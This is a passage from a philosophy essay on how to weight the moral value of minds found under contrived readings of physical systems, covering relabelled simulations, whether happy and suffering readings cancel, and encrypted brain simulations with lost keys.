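This is a good reason to use unequal weights for choices that affect infinitely many people, but choosing between a lollipop and an arm affects only two people. Everyone else is equally well off either way, so we can compare the outcomes without calculating an infinite total. Infinite populations therefore don't justify favouring room 1 in this case.

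Carlsmith's example also concerns where people are, not how they are encoded. All the Joes have ordinary brains that we can read with the same rule. Tomasik's formula includes only the bits needed to read a given physical system, so the room number makes no difference. To test whether his discount is also a prejudice, we need identical experiences in systems that seem to differ in how hard they are to read.

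### Flipping the registers

Suppose a computer simulates a person's brain using registers that each hold a 0 or a 1. An engineer picks n registers and tosses a coin for each one. If the coin lands heads, she swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 in that register. She also adjusts every gate that reads or writes that register, and any connection to a screen or a body, so that the simulation runs as before.

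For example, suppose a gate sets register C to 1 if registers A and B both hold 1, and to 0 otherwise. The coin lands heads for A and C, and tails for B. The new gate must set C to 0 if A holds 0 and B holds 1, and to 1 otherwise.

| Before: A, B → C | After: A, B → C |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |
| 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |

Each row on the right is the row on the left with A and C reversed. If the engineer does this throughout the computer, the relabelling is consistent, and the match covers every row of every gate, including those this run doesn't use. So if the original computer met Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation, the new one does too.

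We could find the person in the new computer by adding a list of the coin tosses to the old decoder. The list takes n bits, and because the tosses were random, it almost certainly can't be shortened much. With n = 100, the person's weight falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An agent who used this weight would rather let 10²⁹ relabelled people suffer than let one original person suffer the same pain.

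If the weight measured how intensely the person felt things, each extra bit in the list would halve the pain of their headache. With ten registers, only about a thousandth of the pain would remain, but the simulated person would complain as much as ever. Joe is in the same situation at the basketball game, and Chalmers's reasons for thinking that Joe's experience doesn't fade apply here too.

But 2⁻ᴷ depends on the shortest decoder, and this one is longer than it needs to be. The results of the coin tosses are already in the hardware, because the engineer had to adjust the gates to fit them. A different decoder could use the gates instead of a list:

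1. Work out from a full description of the computer how each gate responds to every combination of values.
2. Try every possible way of assigning 0 and 1 to the two states of each register, and write down the resulting gates and the run for each assignment.
3. Output whichever of these descriptions comes first in alphabetical order.

The decoder produces the same set of descriptions for the original and the relabelled computer, because relabelling only changes the assignment the decoder starts from. The same description therefore comes first for both. Trying every assignment could take extremely long, but running time doesn't count toward K, and the instruction to try them all is short. The decoder's length doesn't depend on how many coins the engineer tosses.

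The discount for the coin tosses therefore disappears without an appeal to equal concern. An agent who knew only the first decoder would have undervalued the person by an enormous factor, but that error would have come from failing to find the best rule rather than from graded discounting itself.

This works only if the agent accepts the pattern of transitions as the observer, whatever digits represent it. If the agent requires the decoder to output the original 0s and 1s, the decoder needs an extra instruction to restore them. If that instruction is 50 bits long, the relabelled person's weight falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵, however many coins the engineer tossed. A functionalist locates the mind in the pattern, and so has no reason to require the original digits.

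### When there may be no observer

The equal-concern argument applies once there is an observer, but it can't show that a mapping yields one. Suppose we read a wall using a dictionary that matches its molecules to the states of your brain. The person described in the dictionary has all your thoughts, including the thought that they can't tell whether they are a wall. Without further restrictions, Tomasik's criterion gives this person as much weight as you, and does the same for every other person we could read into the wall or anything else. Everything then counts equally, and the agent again can't rank any two acts.

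The register decoder doesn't support the claim that there is a person in the wall. The computer's gates determine how one simulated state leads to the next, but nothing in the wall does this, so the decoder has no brain-like pattern to find there. We can use this difference to deny that the wall contains an observer only if we already have conditions for what counts as implementing a mind. The equal-concern argument assumes such conditions but doesn't provide them. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah proposes one such condition, that the parts of a system's state must be independent of one another by an information-based test.

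Tomasik recognises that his criterion has a "hidden assumption". Asking whether you could tell which brain you are assumes that both brains contain a "you". He discusses a robot that looks up everything it does in a giant table. The robot would claim that it couldn't tell itself apart from you, but he doubts that it would be conscious, because it skips the processing that leads you to your answers. Someone could also paint a sign on a rock to claim that the rock feels just like you. He acknowledges that people can build the conclusion they want into their definition of "you".

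In 2016 he added that it is unclear what counts as telling two minds apart. We might require the person to say correctly which mind they are, but some people can't speak, and others can't even press a button. He suggested instead giving equal weight to all "saliently instantiated" versions of your brain. He recognised that this leaves open what counts as an instantiation. For example, a simulation might leave out the quantum mechanics of individual atoms, and a much cruder model might reproduce your general behaviour without any neurons.

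Partial copies also cause trouble for Chalmers's method of replacing a brain bit by bit. Mallah offers his "partial-brain argument" as a general counterargument to such reasoning. One difficulty arises if the engineer replaces the simulated person's visual system with a recording that sends the right signals to the rest of the brain at the right moments. The person still praises the bright red uniforms. If we insist that the person can't be wrong about seeing red, we can replace more and more of the brain with recordings and conclude that a complete recording sees red.

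Chalmers can answer that his principle covers only replacements that preserve the brain's organisation. If the players had worn green, the recording would still have sent the signals for red, so this person's mind no longer works properly. But during the game, the rest of their brain does exactly what it would have done anyway, and they reason as well as before. If their experience of red can disappear without their noticing, we can be less sure that Joe's couldn't.

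## Do happy and suffering readings of the same object cancel out?

The equal-concern argument supports moral concern for an observer who exists under a strange encoding, but it doesn't help an agent deal with the endless minds that someone could read into a wall. Two other claims would, if correct, let the agent ignore those minds when making choices, even if they exist. Opposite-reading cancellation is the claim that their values sum to zero. The constant-background argument is that no choice changes the sum, whatever it is.

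These two claims are distinct, although both imply that an agent can ignore the popcorn. A background that nobody could change would be irrelevant to every choice even if it were pure misery, whereas readings that cancel would be harmless even if every action created more of them. Neither claim seems to have a standard statement, so the versions below are reconstructions from remarks in essays, forum threads and mailing lists.

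### What a few bits do to a pair

Opposite-reading cancellation needs two premises:

1. For every contrived reading that finds a mind with valence v in an object, another reading of the same object finds a mind with valence −v.
2. The two readings have the same weight.

Under graded discounting, where a reading of K bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, premise 2 is very demanding. Suppose the happy reading takes K bits and has a value of +100, while the suffering reading takes K + d bits and has a value of −100. Together they contribute

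100 × 2^−K − 100 × 2^−(K+d) = 100 × 2^−K × (1 − 2^−d)

so only a fraction 2^−d of the happy reading's contribution cancels.

| Extra bits in the suffering reading (d) | Share that cancels | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | about 0.1% | about 99.9% |
| 50 | less than a trillionth of 1% | nearly all |

The two readings can fail to cancel even if they are roughly equal in complexity. If K is a billion and d is 10, their lengths differ by only one part in a hundred million, but 99.9% of the happy reading's contribution remains.

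A defender of cancellation might point out that a short instruction could turn a happy mind into a suffering one and back again. If that instruction takes 50 bits, neither reading can be more than 50 bits longer than the other. But the difference in length, d, could still be anything from −50 to 50, and full cancellation requires it to be exactly 0.

Some pairs seem very close. In *A simulacrum of revenge*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a djinn who wants to make a human suffer and wonders whether merely imagining the right wavefunction (the mathematical description of a quantum system) would do it. The djinn then accidentally imagines a slightly different wavefunction, in which the human is extremely happy. For such a slight change, d is probably small, but specifying the change still takes some bits. The best candidate for d = 0 may be a single encrypted computation that two equally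 long keys decrypt into two different minds. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses this kind of ambiguity to argue against simulated experience.

### Can a reading swap pleasure and pain?

Premise 1, that an opposite reading always exists, is doubtful for any system whose behaviour depends on its own signals. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a machine that appears to be a reinforcement learner, a program that repeats rewarded actions and drops punished ones. The machine takes action A three times, receives three signals, and goes on choosing A. It then takes A three more times, receives three different signals, and avoids A from then on.

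| Signal | Signed reading | Unsigned reading | Signed reading reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 0110 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| 0111 | 7 | 7 | −7 |
| *The machine keeps choosing A* | | | |
| 1111 | −1 | 15 | 1 |
| 1011 | −5 | 11 | 5 |
| 1000 | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| *The machine avoids A* | | | |

The signed reading uses two's complement, the usual way for computers to store negative numbers, and the machine's behavior makes sense under it. Under the unsigned reading, the machine gives up an action just after that action has produced the highest reward so far. Tomasik says that this reading is still possible but would have to be more complex. The reversed reading, which opposite-reading cancellation needs, would also have to be more complex, because it needs further rules to explain why a learner would seek punishment and avoid reward.

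If a defender also reverses the behaviour, so that choosing A again counts as avoiding it, then "punishment" just means whatever makes the machine repeat a choice, which a functionalist would call reward. The equal-concern argument depends on the same point, that a consistent relabelling leaves an experience unchanged. Anyone who uses that premise to protect relabelled people can't also claim that relabelling turns their happiness into agony.

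However, the machine's behaviour shows only which signals it prefers, not which are good. If we subtract 8 from every number in the signed reading, the first three signals become −5, −2 and −1, and the last three become −9, −13 and −16. The machine still has reason to prefer the first three, but now its life is bad throughout. Subtracting 8 adds only a few bits to the rule. So a reading on which a learner's life is mostly good may have a slightly longer alternative on which the same life is miserable, even though no reading of similar length swaps its pleasures and pains.

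Simpler systems can be interpreted in more ways. Tomasik asks whether a cartoon character who gets beaten up is suffering, or whether he has an unusual physiology that makes injury fun. He considers this question close to fantasy because patterns of pixels are so much simpler than human feelings, but nothing on the screen is evidence for one answer over the other.

With particles, the opposite of a bad reading may not be a good one. Someone could read the repulsion between two electrons as aversion and the attraction between an electron and a proton as liking, which would pair a bad reading with a good one. In Reducing Suffering's *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, Tomasik also considers reading any net force as a sign that a particle is dissatisfied with its state and is trying to change it. On that reading, attraction and repulsion are both bad, so they don't cancel out.

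The wall, at the far end, does not constrain the reading at all, because the dictionary supplies the whole mind and could supply either a happy or a miserable one. Premise 1 therefore holds there. But the length of each reading then depends on how many bits it takes to describe the mind, and there is no obvious reason why a happy mind and its miserable opposite should take exactly the same number.

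### Averages instead of pairs

A defender of cancellation could give up the claim that every happy reading has an exact suffering counterpart, and hope that the differences average out. Suppose an object has a million readings of equal weight, and a coin toss decides whether each one is happy (+1) or suffering (−1). The total will typically be about a thousand away from zero, so about 99.9% of the weight cancels.

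The readings nearly cancel only if they have equal weights and each is equally likely to be happy or suffering. If each extra bit of length halves a reading's weight, one that is 20 bits shorter than the others counts for as much as 2²⁰ of them, slightly more than all million readings. If the weights are equal but 51% of the readings are of suffering, the total is about −20,000, far beyond what chance would produce.

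There is some reason to doubt that happy and suffering readings are equally likely. *A review of what affective neuroscience knows about valence* predicts that if we configured conscious systems at random, states of low valence would outnumber states of high valence, on the grounds that pleasure requires coordination and is easily disrupted, just as it's easier to destroy something valuable than to create it. It suggests that this may be connected with the fact that bodies have dedicated receptors for harm but none that respond directly to pleasure.

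Even if the writer is right about the numbers of happy and miserable configurations, those numbers don't determine the weights. Suppose there are a thousand times as many miserable configurations as happy ones, but the happy ones are more orderly and so take ten fewer bits to describe. Each happy configuration then has about a thousand times the weight of a miserable one, so the two groups have roughly equal total weight. With slightly different figures, either group could outweigh the other by a large factor. Nobody knows the real figures, so an agent might reasonably have no opinion about whether the total is positive or negative. That is different from knowing that the total is zero, and an agent who later learned more about valence would have to revise its choices.

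### Why unweighted sums don't help

Someone who dislikes graded discounting might hope to use cancellation in its place, giving every reading full weight and letting the happy and suffering ones offset each other. The difficulty is that infinitely many readings of each kind have no definite sum. If every happy reading is worth +1 and every suffering one −1, we can add them up in any of these ways:

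- (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0
- 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1
- (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + … grows without limit

All three lines use every reading exactly once. The third looks as if it has more happy readings only because they come earlier, and there are always more suffering readings to add later. Unlike numbers on a page, the readings of a rock don't come in an order, so they cancel only relative to an order that somebody chose.

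Without weights, the constant-background argument has the same problem, because it has to subtract one infinite background from another. The result depends on how we match the minds in the two outcomes. If we match each mind in one with an identical mind in the other, every difference is zero. But if both outcomes contain infinitely many identical torture victims, we can also match all the victims in the first with all but one of those in the second, which makes the second outcome worse by one victim. Neither matching is more correct.

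Weighting the readings solves this if the total stays finite when we count every value as positive, because a standard theorem then guarantees the same sum in any order. The weights 2⁻ᴷ meet this condition as long as the values of minds don't grow faster than the weights shrink. So neither claim can replace the discount, because both have a definite meaning only for an agent who already weights readings by something like 2⁻ᴷ.

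### The same minds in every rock

Remarks close to the constant-background argument are easier to find. In 2006 Stathis Papaioannou argued on everything-list, the mailing list where Wei Dai proposed UDASSA, that if some computations are conscious without any input from their surroundings, then every rock is constantly running all of them. Normally, he said, it doesn't matter that a rock implements a computation, just as it doesn't matter that it contains a bust of Einstein, unless someone is around to appreciate it. Conscious computations would be an exception. He presented this as an absurdity that computationalists have to face, not as a reason to be unconcerned about rocks. But if every rock always holds the same minds, it seems to follow that nothing we do to a rock matters.

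Brent Meeker (2006), in *Re: computationalism and supervenience*, objected that a rock whose states just alternate between 1 and 0 can't be computing pi, and that arguments from information theory would rule this out. He didn't give the arguments, but algorithmic information theory provides a suitable one and also makes the constant-background argument precise.

As in the sandstorm fraction, let K(c|p) be the length of the shortest program that describes a mind c when given a record of the object p, and K(c) the length of the shortest one that does so with no input. If every program that finds the mind counts, as in Almond's measure, the coding theorem, which the mathematician Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, gives their total weight:

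Σ 2^(−length of q) ≈ 2^−K(c|p)

where the sum runs over every program q that outputs c when given p, and ≈ means "equal to within a constant factor".

The total can't be smaller than 2^−K(c|p), because the shortest program is one of those in the sum. To see why it can't be much larger, suppose that a huge number of long programs together gave c a weight of more than 2⁻²⁰:

1. Run all programs side by side with p as their input, and keep a running total of the weight behind each output.
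2. Whenever an output's total passes 2⁻²⁰, add that output to a list.
3. All the weights together come to at most 1, so the list can never contain more than 2²⁰ outputs, and a 20-bit number is enough to pick out any one of them.
4. A program that contains the instructions for making the list and the 20-bit number for c will therefore output c.

So if many long programs find c, a short one does too. (This sketch also needs a few bits to state the threshold, which the full proof avoids.)

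A rock's record doesn't help describe a mind, so K(c|p) is about the same as K(c), and the mind's total weight in the rock is about 2^−K(c). This value doesn't depend on the rock, so the weight is about the same for every rock, wall and bag of popcorn. Meeker's alternating rock is an extreme case, because a reader has to supply the whole calculation to get pi from it.

A brain or computer is different because its record makes the description much shorter. Take a mind that needs 1,000 bits to describe from scratch:

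| Object | K(c given the object) | Bits that the object saves | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | about 1,000 | about 0 | about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Wall | about 1,000 | about 0 | about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Brain of the person in question | 10 | 990 | 2⁻¹⁰ |

A comment on *The cacophony hypothesis* makes the same point without mathematics. Someone with a real simulation of Alice can step through it and find out her favourite flavour of ice cream, but someone who claims that the atoms of a pebble simulate Alice can't learn anything about her from the pebble.

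This suggests measuring what an object adds by subtracting the background:

V(c) × (2^−K(c|p) − 2^−K(c))

where V(c) is the value of the mind. The rock's contribution is now close to zero, and the brain's has hardly changed. Like the sandstorm fraction, the subtraction also leaves little weight for the two-state machines in every object.

### How constant is the background?

The coding theorem holds only to within a constant factor, which is too large an error to ignore when subtracting one weight from another. If a mind gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ from one rock and 2⁻⁹⁹⁹ from another, the difference is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as large as the first rock's whole contribution.

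Programs that don't read the object's record contribute the same amount everywhere, so their share drops out. Other programs read it, and a rock's record might happen to contain a string of digits that a program can copy instead of storing, which would save a few bits. Such matches are rare, because the chance that a random record saves j bits is at most about 2^−j, so fewer than about one rock in a thousand will save many more than ten bits. Shaking the popcorn could still create or destroy a match, and for a typical bag this could change a mind's weight by an amount comparable to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent can ignore a change that small only because of the discount, since the constant-background argument doesn't remove it.

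The background is also unlikely to be zero. It is the sum of V(c) × 2^−K(c) over all minds, and the simplest minds with any welfare dominate it. If the simplest is a suffering mind of 100 bits with a value of −10, and the next is a happy mind of 101 bits with a value of +10, the two together contribute −5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a small amount of net suffering, to every rock.

If the background isn't zero, the total depends on how many objects there are. Breaking a rock in two creates two objects, each with the full background, so counting them separately doubles the suffering. Tomasik's formula makes this problem much worse because it allows any part of the universe to count as a system. A speck of 1,000 atoms contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 different groups of atoms. If each group counts as an object and gives a certain mind a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the speck gives that mind a total weight of about 1, which is roughly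 a thousand times what the brain in the table gives it and would double with one more atom.

The best solution is to reduce each group's weight according to the information needed to specify it. Picking one group out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 1,000 bits, so each group's weight falls by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the speck's total returns to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This amounts to treating the whole universe as one object and counting the background once. UDASSA's finding rule does something similar. But location then affects weight, which brings back Carlsmith's complaint about the people in the higher-numbered rooms.

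In Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers whether anyone could physically change the background. He notes that if sentience in fundamental physics were proportional to energy, nobody could change the total amount of sentience, because energy is conserved. A law of physics would then support the constant-background argument. But he is unsure that sentience works this way, and he lists other possibilities. For example, processes in the sun might be more painful than those in asteroids, in which case a very advanced civilisation might be able to reduce the total pain.

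### Copies that win whatever happens

Tomasik comes close to the constant-background argument in an example about betting. Suppose someone uploads a person's brain and runs one copy in a blue room and two in a red room. Each copy has to bet on the colour of its room without seeing it. All three receive the same inputs, so they all make the same bet. If the uploaded person identifies with all three copies and wants as many of them as possible to win, they should bet on red, because two of the three will then win.

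Suppose the person also identifies with versions of themselves found in contrived readings of the walls of buildings. In some reading of a wall, they win the money whatever happens in the coloured rooms. As Tomasik says on Reducing Suffering, "it doesn't much matter what it chooses", where "it" is the person's algorithm.

He treats this as a reason to leave the walls out. The software copies will carry out whatever the person decides, whereas nearly all the copies in the walls stop matching the person at the next step. Someone could extend the dictionary afterwards to preserve the match, but he gives such readings extraordinarily low weight. He therefore relies on the discount too, because without it the readings in the walls would far outweigh the three copies, and the constant-background argument, which was only supposed to make the walls irrelevant, would make the bet pointless.

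The roboticist Hans Moravec's view has a similar effect on a larger scale. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, published in Telepolis, he argues that the abstract relationships that make up a mind exist independently, and that a robot, a simulator or even a book describing the action is only a way of viewing them, as is a biological brain. If minds exist regardless of what happens to the things we view them through, the background really is constant, but it includes everyone we know. An agent who wants to ignore walls and still feed hungry children needs a background that covers only the walls, and the number of bits an object saves is one way to separate the two.

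### Cancelled agony

Even if d is exactly 0 and a happy reading cancels a suffering one, the happy mind does nothing to relieve the agony of any real person the suffering reading picks out. Ball (2025), in *Part 2 where I part ways*, holds that only an individual's conscious experience matters morally, and that there is no "sum of pain and pleasure" over and above the individuals. On this view, a total of zero doesn't describe anyone's experience.

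This is a strong objection to opposite-reading cancellation, which relies entirely on offsetting one mind's agony with another's happiness. It doesn't affect the constant-background argument in the same way, because if the same victims suffer equally whatever the agent does, even someone who refuses to add up different people's welfare can see that the choice makes no difference to any of them.

If a weight is instead the probability that a reading picks out a real mind, two opposite readings of equal weight are like a gamble with equal chances of great happiness and great suffering. The expected value is zero, but if only one of the two minds is real, the other can't offset its happiness or suffering. A cautious agent might give up a good deal to avoid the gamble.

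Many people also think that suffering counts for more than happiness. The video-maker Benthamite describes a version on which it takes two units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering. Two readings worth +100 and −100 then no longer balance at d = 0, because the suffering counts as −200. They balance only if the happy reading is one bit shorter, which doubles its weight. In general, if suffering counts k times as much, balance requires

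d = log₂ k

If the suffering counts 1,000 times as much as the happiness, the happy reading must be about ten bits shorter to balance it. If no amount of happiness can outweigh the suffering, no difference in length will balance them.

Benthamite reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so it is unclear what it means to put them on one scale. Benthamite replies that we can define one unit of happiness by the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering by the brain that would suffer most, built from the same number. This supplies a scale, but fixing the energy the brains use instead of the number of particles might give a different one. Ord's objection is at least as serious for opposite-reading cancellation, which needs the two values to be exactly equal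 and opposite, because it's unclear what would make them so without a natural unit.

The same disagreement came up in a discussion of *Ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted computations*. One participant said they would rather be terminated than become someone who wanted to be tortured forever. Another answered that minimising suffering is an arbitrary goal and that maximising happiness is at least as valid. A third was "happy to break that symmetry", and would more readily override a future self's wish to suffer than one not to be happy.

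For someone like the third participant, even a perfectly balanced background is bad, and a larger one is worse. According to Reducing Suffering, if fundamental physical processes contain a great deal of suffering, they presumably contain a great deal of happiness too. People who mainly want to create happiness might then try to make these processes more active, while people who mainly want to prevent suffering would try to make them less active.

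## What do the accounts say about an encrypted mind?

An encrypted simulation of a person has the causal structure that a functionalist requires, but nobody can find the person in it without the secret key. The accounts can therefore differ about the simulation. They can also differ on the practical question of whether destroying the key makes the torture of a simulated person matter less.

### Computing on scrambled data

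With ordinary encryption, anyone who wants to compute with a message has to decrypt it first. Fully homomorphic encryption removes that step. A computer processes the scrambled data without the key and produces a scrambled result, which only the key holder can read. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009 and later explained the idea with a simple version:

- The secret key is an odd number, such as 101.
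- To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), add a small random even number and a random multiple of the key.
- To decrypt, divide by the key and look at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0.

For example, 1 might become 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714, and 0 might become 0 + 4 + 12 × 101 = 1,216. Someone without the key can add these numbers to get 1,930, which leaves a remainder of 11 and so decrypts to 1. They can also multiply them to get 868,224, which leaves a remainder of 28 and so decrypts to 0. Both answers are correct, since 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 × 0 = 0.

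Additions and multiplications like these are enough to build any logic circuit. Resch (2017) pointed out on everything-list that such a circuit could therefore compute a brain's next state from its present one. He imagined giving someone an encrypted scan of his brain, which they run for a simulated year and return. When he decrypts the result, he has the state of his brain after that simulated year.

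The remainders grow with each multiplication (7 and 4 became 28), and once they pass 101 the answers come out wrong. Gentry's remedy, called bootstrapping, is to run decryption under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. Decryption involves taking a remainder, which a computer that can only add and multiply cannot do directly, so Mui (2025), in *Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials*, approximates that step with a long sum close to a sine wave.

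### Aaronson's lost key

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with this thought experiment. Suppose we run an encrypted simulation of your brain and hide the only copy of the key in another galaxy. Everyone in our galaxy sees only a machine turning random-looking strings into other random-looking strings. Is the machine producing your consciousness?

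The causal structure suggests that it is. If we replaced a number that stands for 0 with one that stands for 1, later numbers would change as the simulated brain requires, so the machine meets Chalmers's conditions. But nobody can feasibly find the brain's states in it. In an ordinary simulation, a scientist could look for signals from the eyes or notice that the brain had returned to an earlier state. Encryption removes these clues by representing the same bit with a different random number each time. It hides the data but not the program, so the scientist may know that the machine is simulating a brain but be unable to tell whether the person is happy or in agony. If the program simulates physics in general, even the presence of a brain is hidden.

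Aaronson tentatively proposes, as an extra condition for consciousness, that a system must keep amplifying microscopic events into large-scale records that nothing can undo. An ordinary digital simulation doesn't do this, so it wouldn't be conscious, with or without encryption. If we built a simulation that did, the amplified events would happen outside the encryption and leak information. Aaronson admits that he has no convincing independent argument for the condition, and recommends it because it would solve many puzzles at once. If he is right, an ordinary digital simulation of a torture victim was never conscious, so destroying the encryption key makes no difference to anyone's suffering.

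He also questions what it means to torture a fully reversible system, since someone could run it backwards and erase every trace of what happened. This does little to address concern about how the victim feels before the reversal.

A commenter on *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a forum thread about the talk, thinks the decryption key matters only as evidence. In the commenter's example, two encrypted minds of the same design, Alice and Charlie, are working out whether they are conscious. Charlie's key works, and his decrypted answer is a convincing proof that he is. Alice's keeper ruins her key by getting it wet, so her answer can't be read. It would be very odd if the accident had ended her consciousness rather than our ability to check it.

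### From digital minds to encrypted ones

Jessica Taylor's essay of October 2025, *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues in eleven steps that encrypted minds are probably conscious and that this tells us something about reality. The first four steps set up the terms. Let p be a complete physical description of the universe and m a description of the minds in it, mainly of what they believe. Both depend on r, a description of everything real, which may include facts outside physics (if our universe is a simulation, for example). Taylor assumes that the same physics always comes with the same minds, so some function h takes us from one to the other:

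m = h(p)

She doesn't assume that anyone could compute h in a reasonable time. The argument then continues:

5. A digital computer can be conscious. Taylor relies partly on Chalmers's fading qualia argument.
6. Secure homomorphic encryption is possible, even against quantum computers. This is widely believed but unproven.
7. An encrypted simulation of a conscious mind is conscious if the key is nearby. A company that encrypted its simulated workers and decrypted their finished work would not have obtained the work without anyone experiencing it.
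8. Moving the key a centimetre further away changes nothing. By repetition, neither does moving it a light-year away.
9. Destroying the distant key changes nothing, because a mind can't depend on an event a light-year away that it has no way of observing.
10. The encrypted mind knows things, such as what it is experiencing, that nobody could feasibly work out from the physics. "Feasibly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

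Step 8 looks like the argument about the heap of sand, but Taylor gives a separate reason for it. Suppose the computer finishes its run while the key is far away, and someone then brings the key back. The decrypted record contains the worker's complaints of pain and perhaps a paper about consciousness. If nobody felt anything during the run, we have the complete results of a conscious process that never took place. Decryption could hardly have created the pain, since it is a routine translation of the output.

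Someone who accepts step 7 therefore has little reason to resist steps 8 and 9. To reject step 7, a functionalist would have to explain why this layer of software between a program and the hardware makes a difference when ordinary ones don't. Taylor's argument implies that destroying the key wouldn't make the torture matter less. Bruno Marchal, replying to Resch on everything-list, similarly said that deleting the key would change nothing from the encrypted person's point of view, although the person would be unlikely to appear again to anyone who had lost the key.

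### Taylor's trilemma

If step 10 is correct, nobody can feasibly compute h. In step 11, Taylor asks whether someone who knew everything real, including any facts outside physics, could feasibly work out the contents of minds. She sees three possibilities:

- **Mind exceeds reality (path A).** Even complete knowledge of reality wouldn't make the encrypted experience feasible to compute.
- **Reality computes more than physics (path B).** We could break the codes of creatures living in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid universe that our computers can run. Whatever underlies our universe might be able to break ours.
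- **Reality contains more information than physics (path C).** Facts about what people experience might exist alongside the facts about particles, so that nobody needs to reconstruct them.

Taylor finds path A the least intuitive and thinks that B or C is more likely. Either would make strict physicalism false.

J Bostock, a commenter, finds path A the most intuitive, and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents efficient to compute. Another commenter compares the case to a rainbow, and argues that physics settles how a rainbow looks to an observer even if calculating its appearance from every particle is infeasible, yet we don't conclude that rainbows involve anything beyond physics. Taylor replies that the rainbow calculation may not be infeasible, whereas encryption provides a definite case of infeasibility. She also thinks that if a hard computation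 produces someone's experience, that computation has to happen somewhere.

This last reply seems to rest on a confusion between producing an experience and reading it. The encrypted machine computes each new state in a feasible time, and the person's thoughts don't depend on anyone decrypting them. Only an outsider's translation is infeasible. Physics can therefore determine what the person experiences even if no one can read it, which is a much less mysterious version of path A.

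Bostock also wondered whether finding the mind is hard, given that encryption is just a reversible map from one set of states to another. Taylor answered that if the encryption is secure, searching for the right high-level description must be hard too. Adele Lopez raised a different problem by replacing the conscious mind with a simulated robot that "knows" what its sensors detect. She argued that many functions could link the physics to the robot's states, and thought we can set aside the contrived ones because of their complexity. For graded discounting, this raises the question of how much complexity a secret key adds.

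### Does a longer key mean a smaller weight?

Another commenter in the thread about Aaronson's talk claimed that an encrypted mind is conscious, but that its measure falls exponentially with the length of the key. A 256-bit key would then multiply a person's measure by 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. An agent who weighted people by their measure would rather let 10⁷⁶ encrypted people suffer than one unencrypted person. A torturer could also reduce the harm, as this view counts it, by switching to a 512-bit key, which would lower the multiplier to about 10⁻¹⁵⁴.

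The claim assumes that the decoder has to contain the key. But K charges only for the length of a program, and a short program can search for the key:

1. Go through every string of 256 bits.
2. Test each one against the encrypted copy of the key that the machine uses for bootstrapping.
3. Decrypt the run with the string that passes.

The machine already contains the decryption procedure, because bootstrapping runs it, so the decoder may need only a pointer to it. If the search instructions take 40 bits, the person's weight falls by a factor of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, instead of 2²⁵⁶. Doubling the length of the key adds only about one bit to the instructions, to state the new length. The search would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion keys per second, but K doesn't depend on running time.

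The decoder can usually recognise the right key even without the encrypted copy, because wrong keys produce noise. Suppose the probability that noise looks like an orderly run of a brain is 2⁻³⁰⁰. With 2²⁵⁶ keys, the expected number of wrong keys whose output looks orderly is 2²⁵⁶ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁴, or less than one in ten trillion. Even a brief simulation of a brain contains far more than 300 bits of order.

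Under ordinary graded discounting, destroying the key can reduce the victim's moral weight only slightly. A decoder would have to search for the key instead of copying it from a nearby drawer, and the instructions for searching may be a little longer.

### Charging for running time

Leonid Levin, who proved the coding theorem, also proposed a measure of complexity that takes running time into account:

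Kt = the smallest value of (length of program in bits + log₂ of its running time in steps)

A weight of 2^−Kt halves whenever a program becomes one bit longer or takes twice as long to run. Under this weight, searching for the key adds 40 bits to Kt for the instructions and at least 256 for the 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Storing the key in the decoder adds only 256 bits, so the penalty that the commenter expected returns.

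If the key still exists, the decoder can copy it, as long as it can specify the key's location. The table shows roughly how many bits the key adds if the location is given to the nearest centimetre, excluding the bits common to all the decoders.

| Where the key is | Bits added under K | Bits added under Kt | Weight under Kt compared with no encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a metre | 22 | 22 | 1 in 4 million |
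| Within a light-year | 40 | 181 | about 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| As far as the Andromeda galaxy | 40 | 245 | about 10⁻⁷⁴ |
| Destroyed | 40 | 256 | about 10⁻⁷⁷ |

Under Kt, hiding the key in another galaxy reduces the victim's weight almost as much as destroying the key. Each doubling of the distance multiplies the number of possible locations by eight, which cuts the victim's weight to an eighth. Taylor considers such gradual fading in step 8 and rejects it because the victim's behaviour doesn't change as the key moves away.

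An agent who used these weights could make the torture matter less by destroying a key. Suppose it has time either to switch off the computer or to burn the key on the desk beside it. Burning the key reduces the victim's weight by a factor of about 10⁷⁰, so the agent would consider the two options almost equally good, even though burning the key would not stop the torture.

There are some reasons to count the time that decoding takes. Kt is computable, unlike K, and reflects what anyone could actually find. But an agent can help a mind it can't read, because switching off the machine doesn't require the key. Aaronson's point about waterfalls, that a decoder may be doing all the computation itself, doesn't apply well either. Searching for a key is nothing like simulating a brain, and the machine still does the computing that the brain needs.

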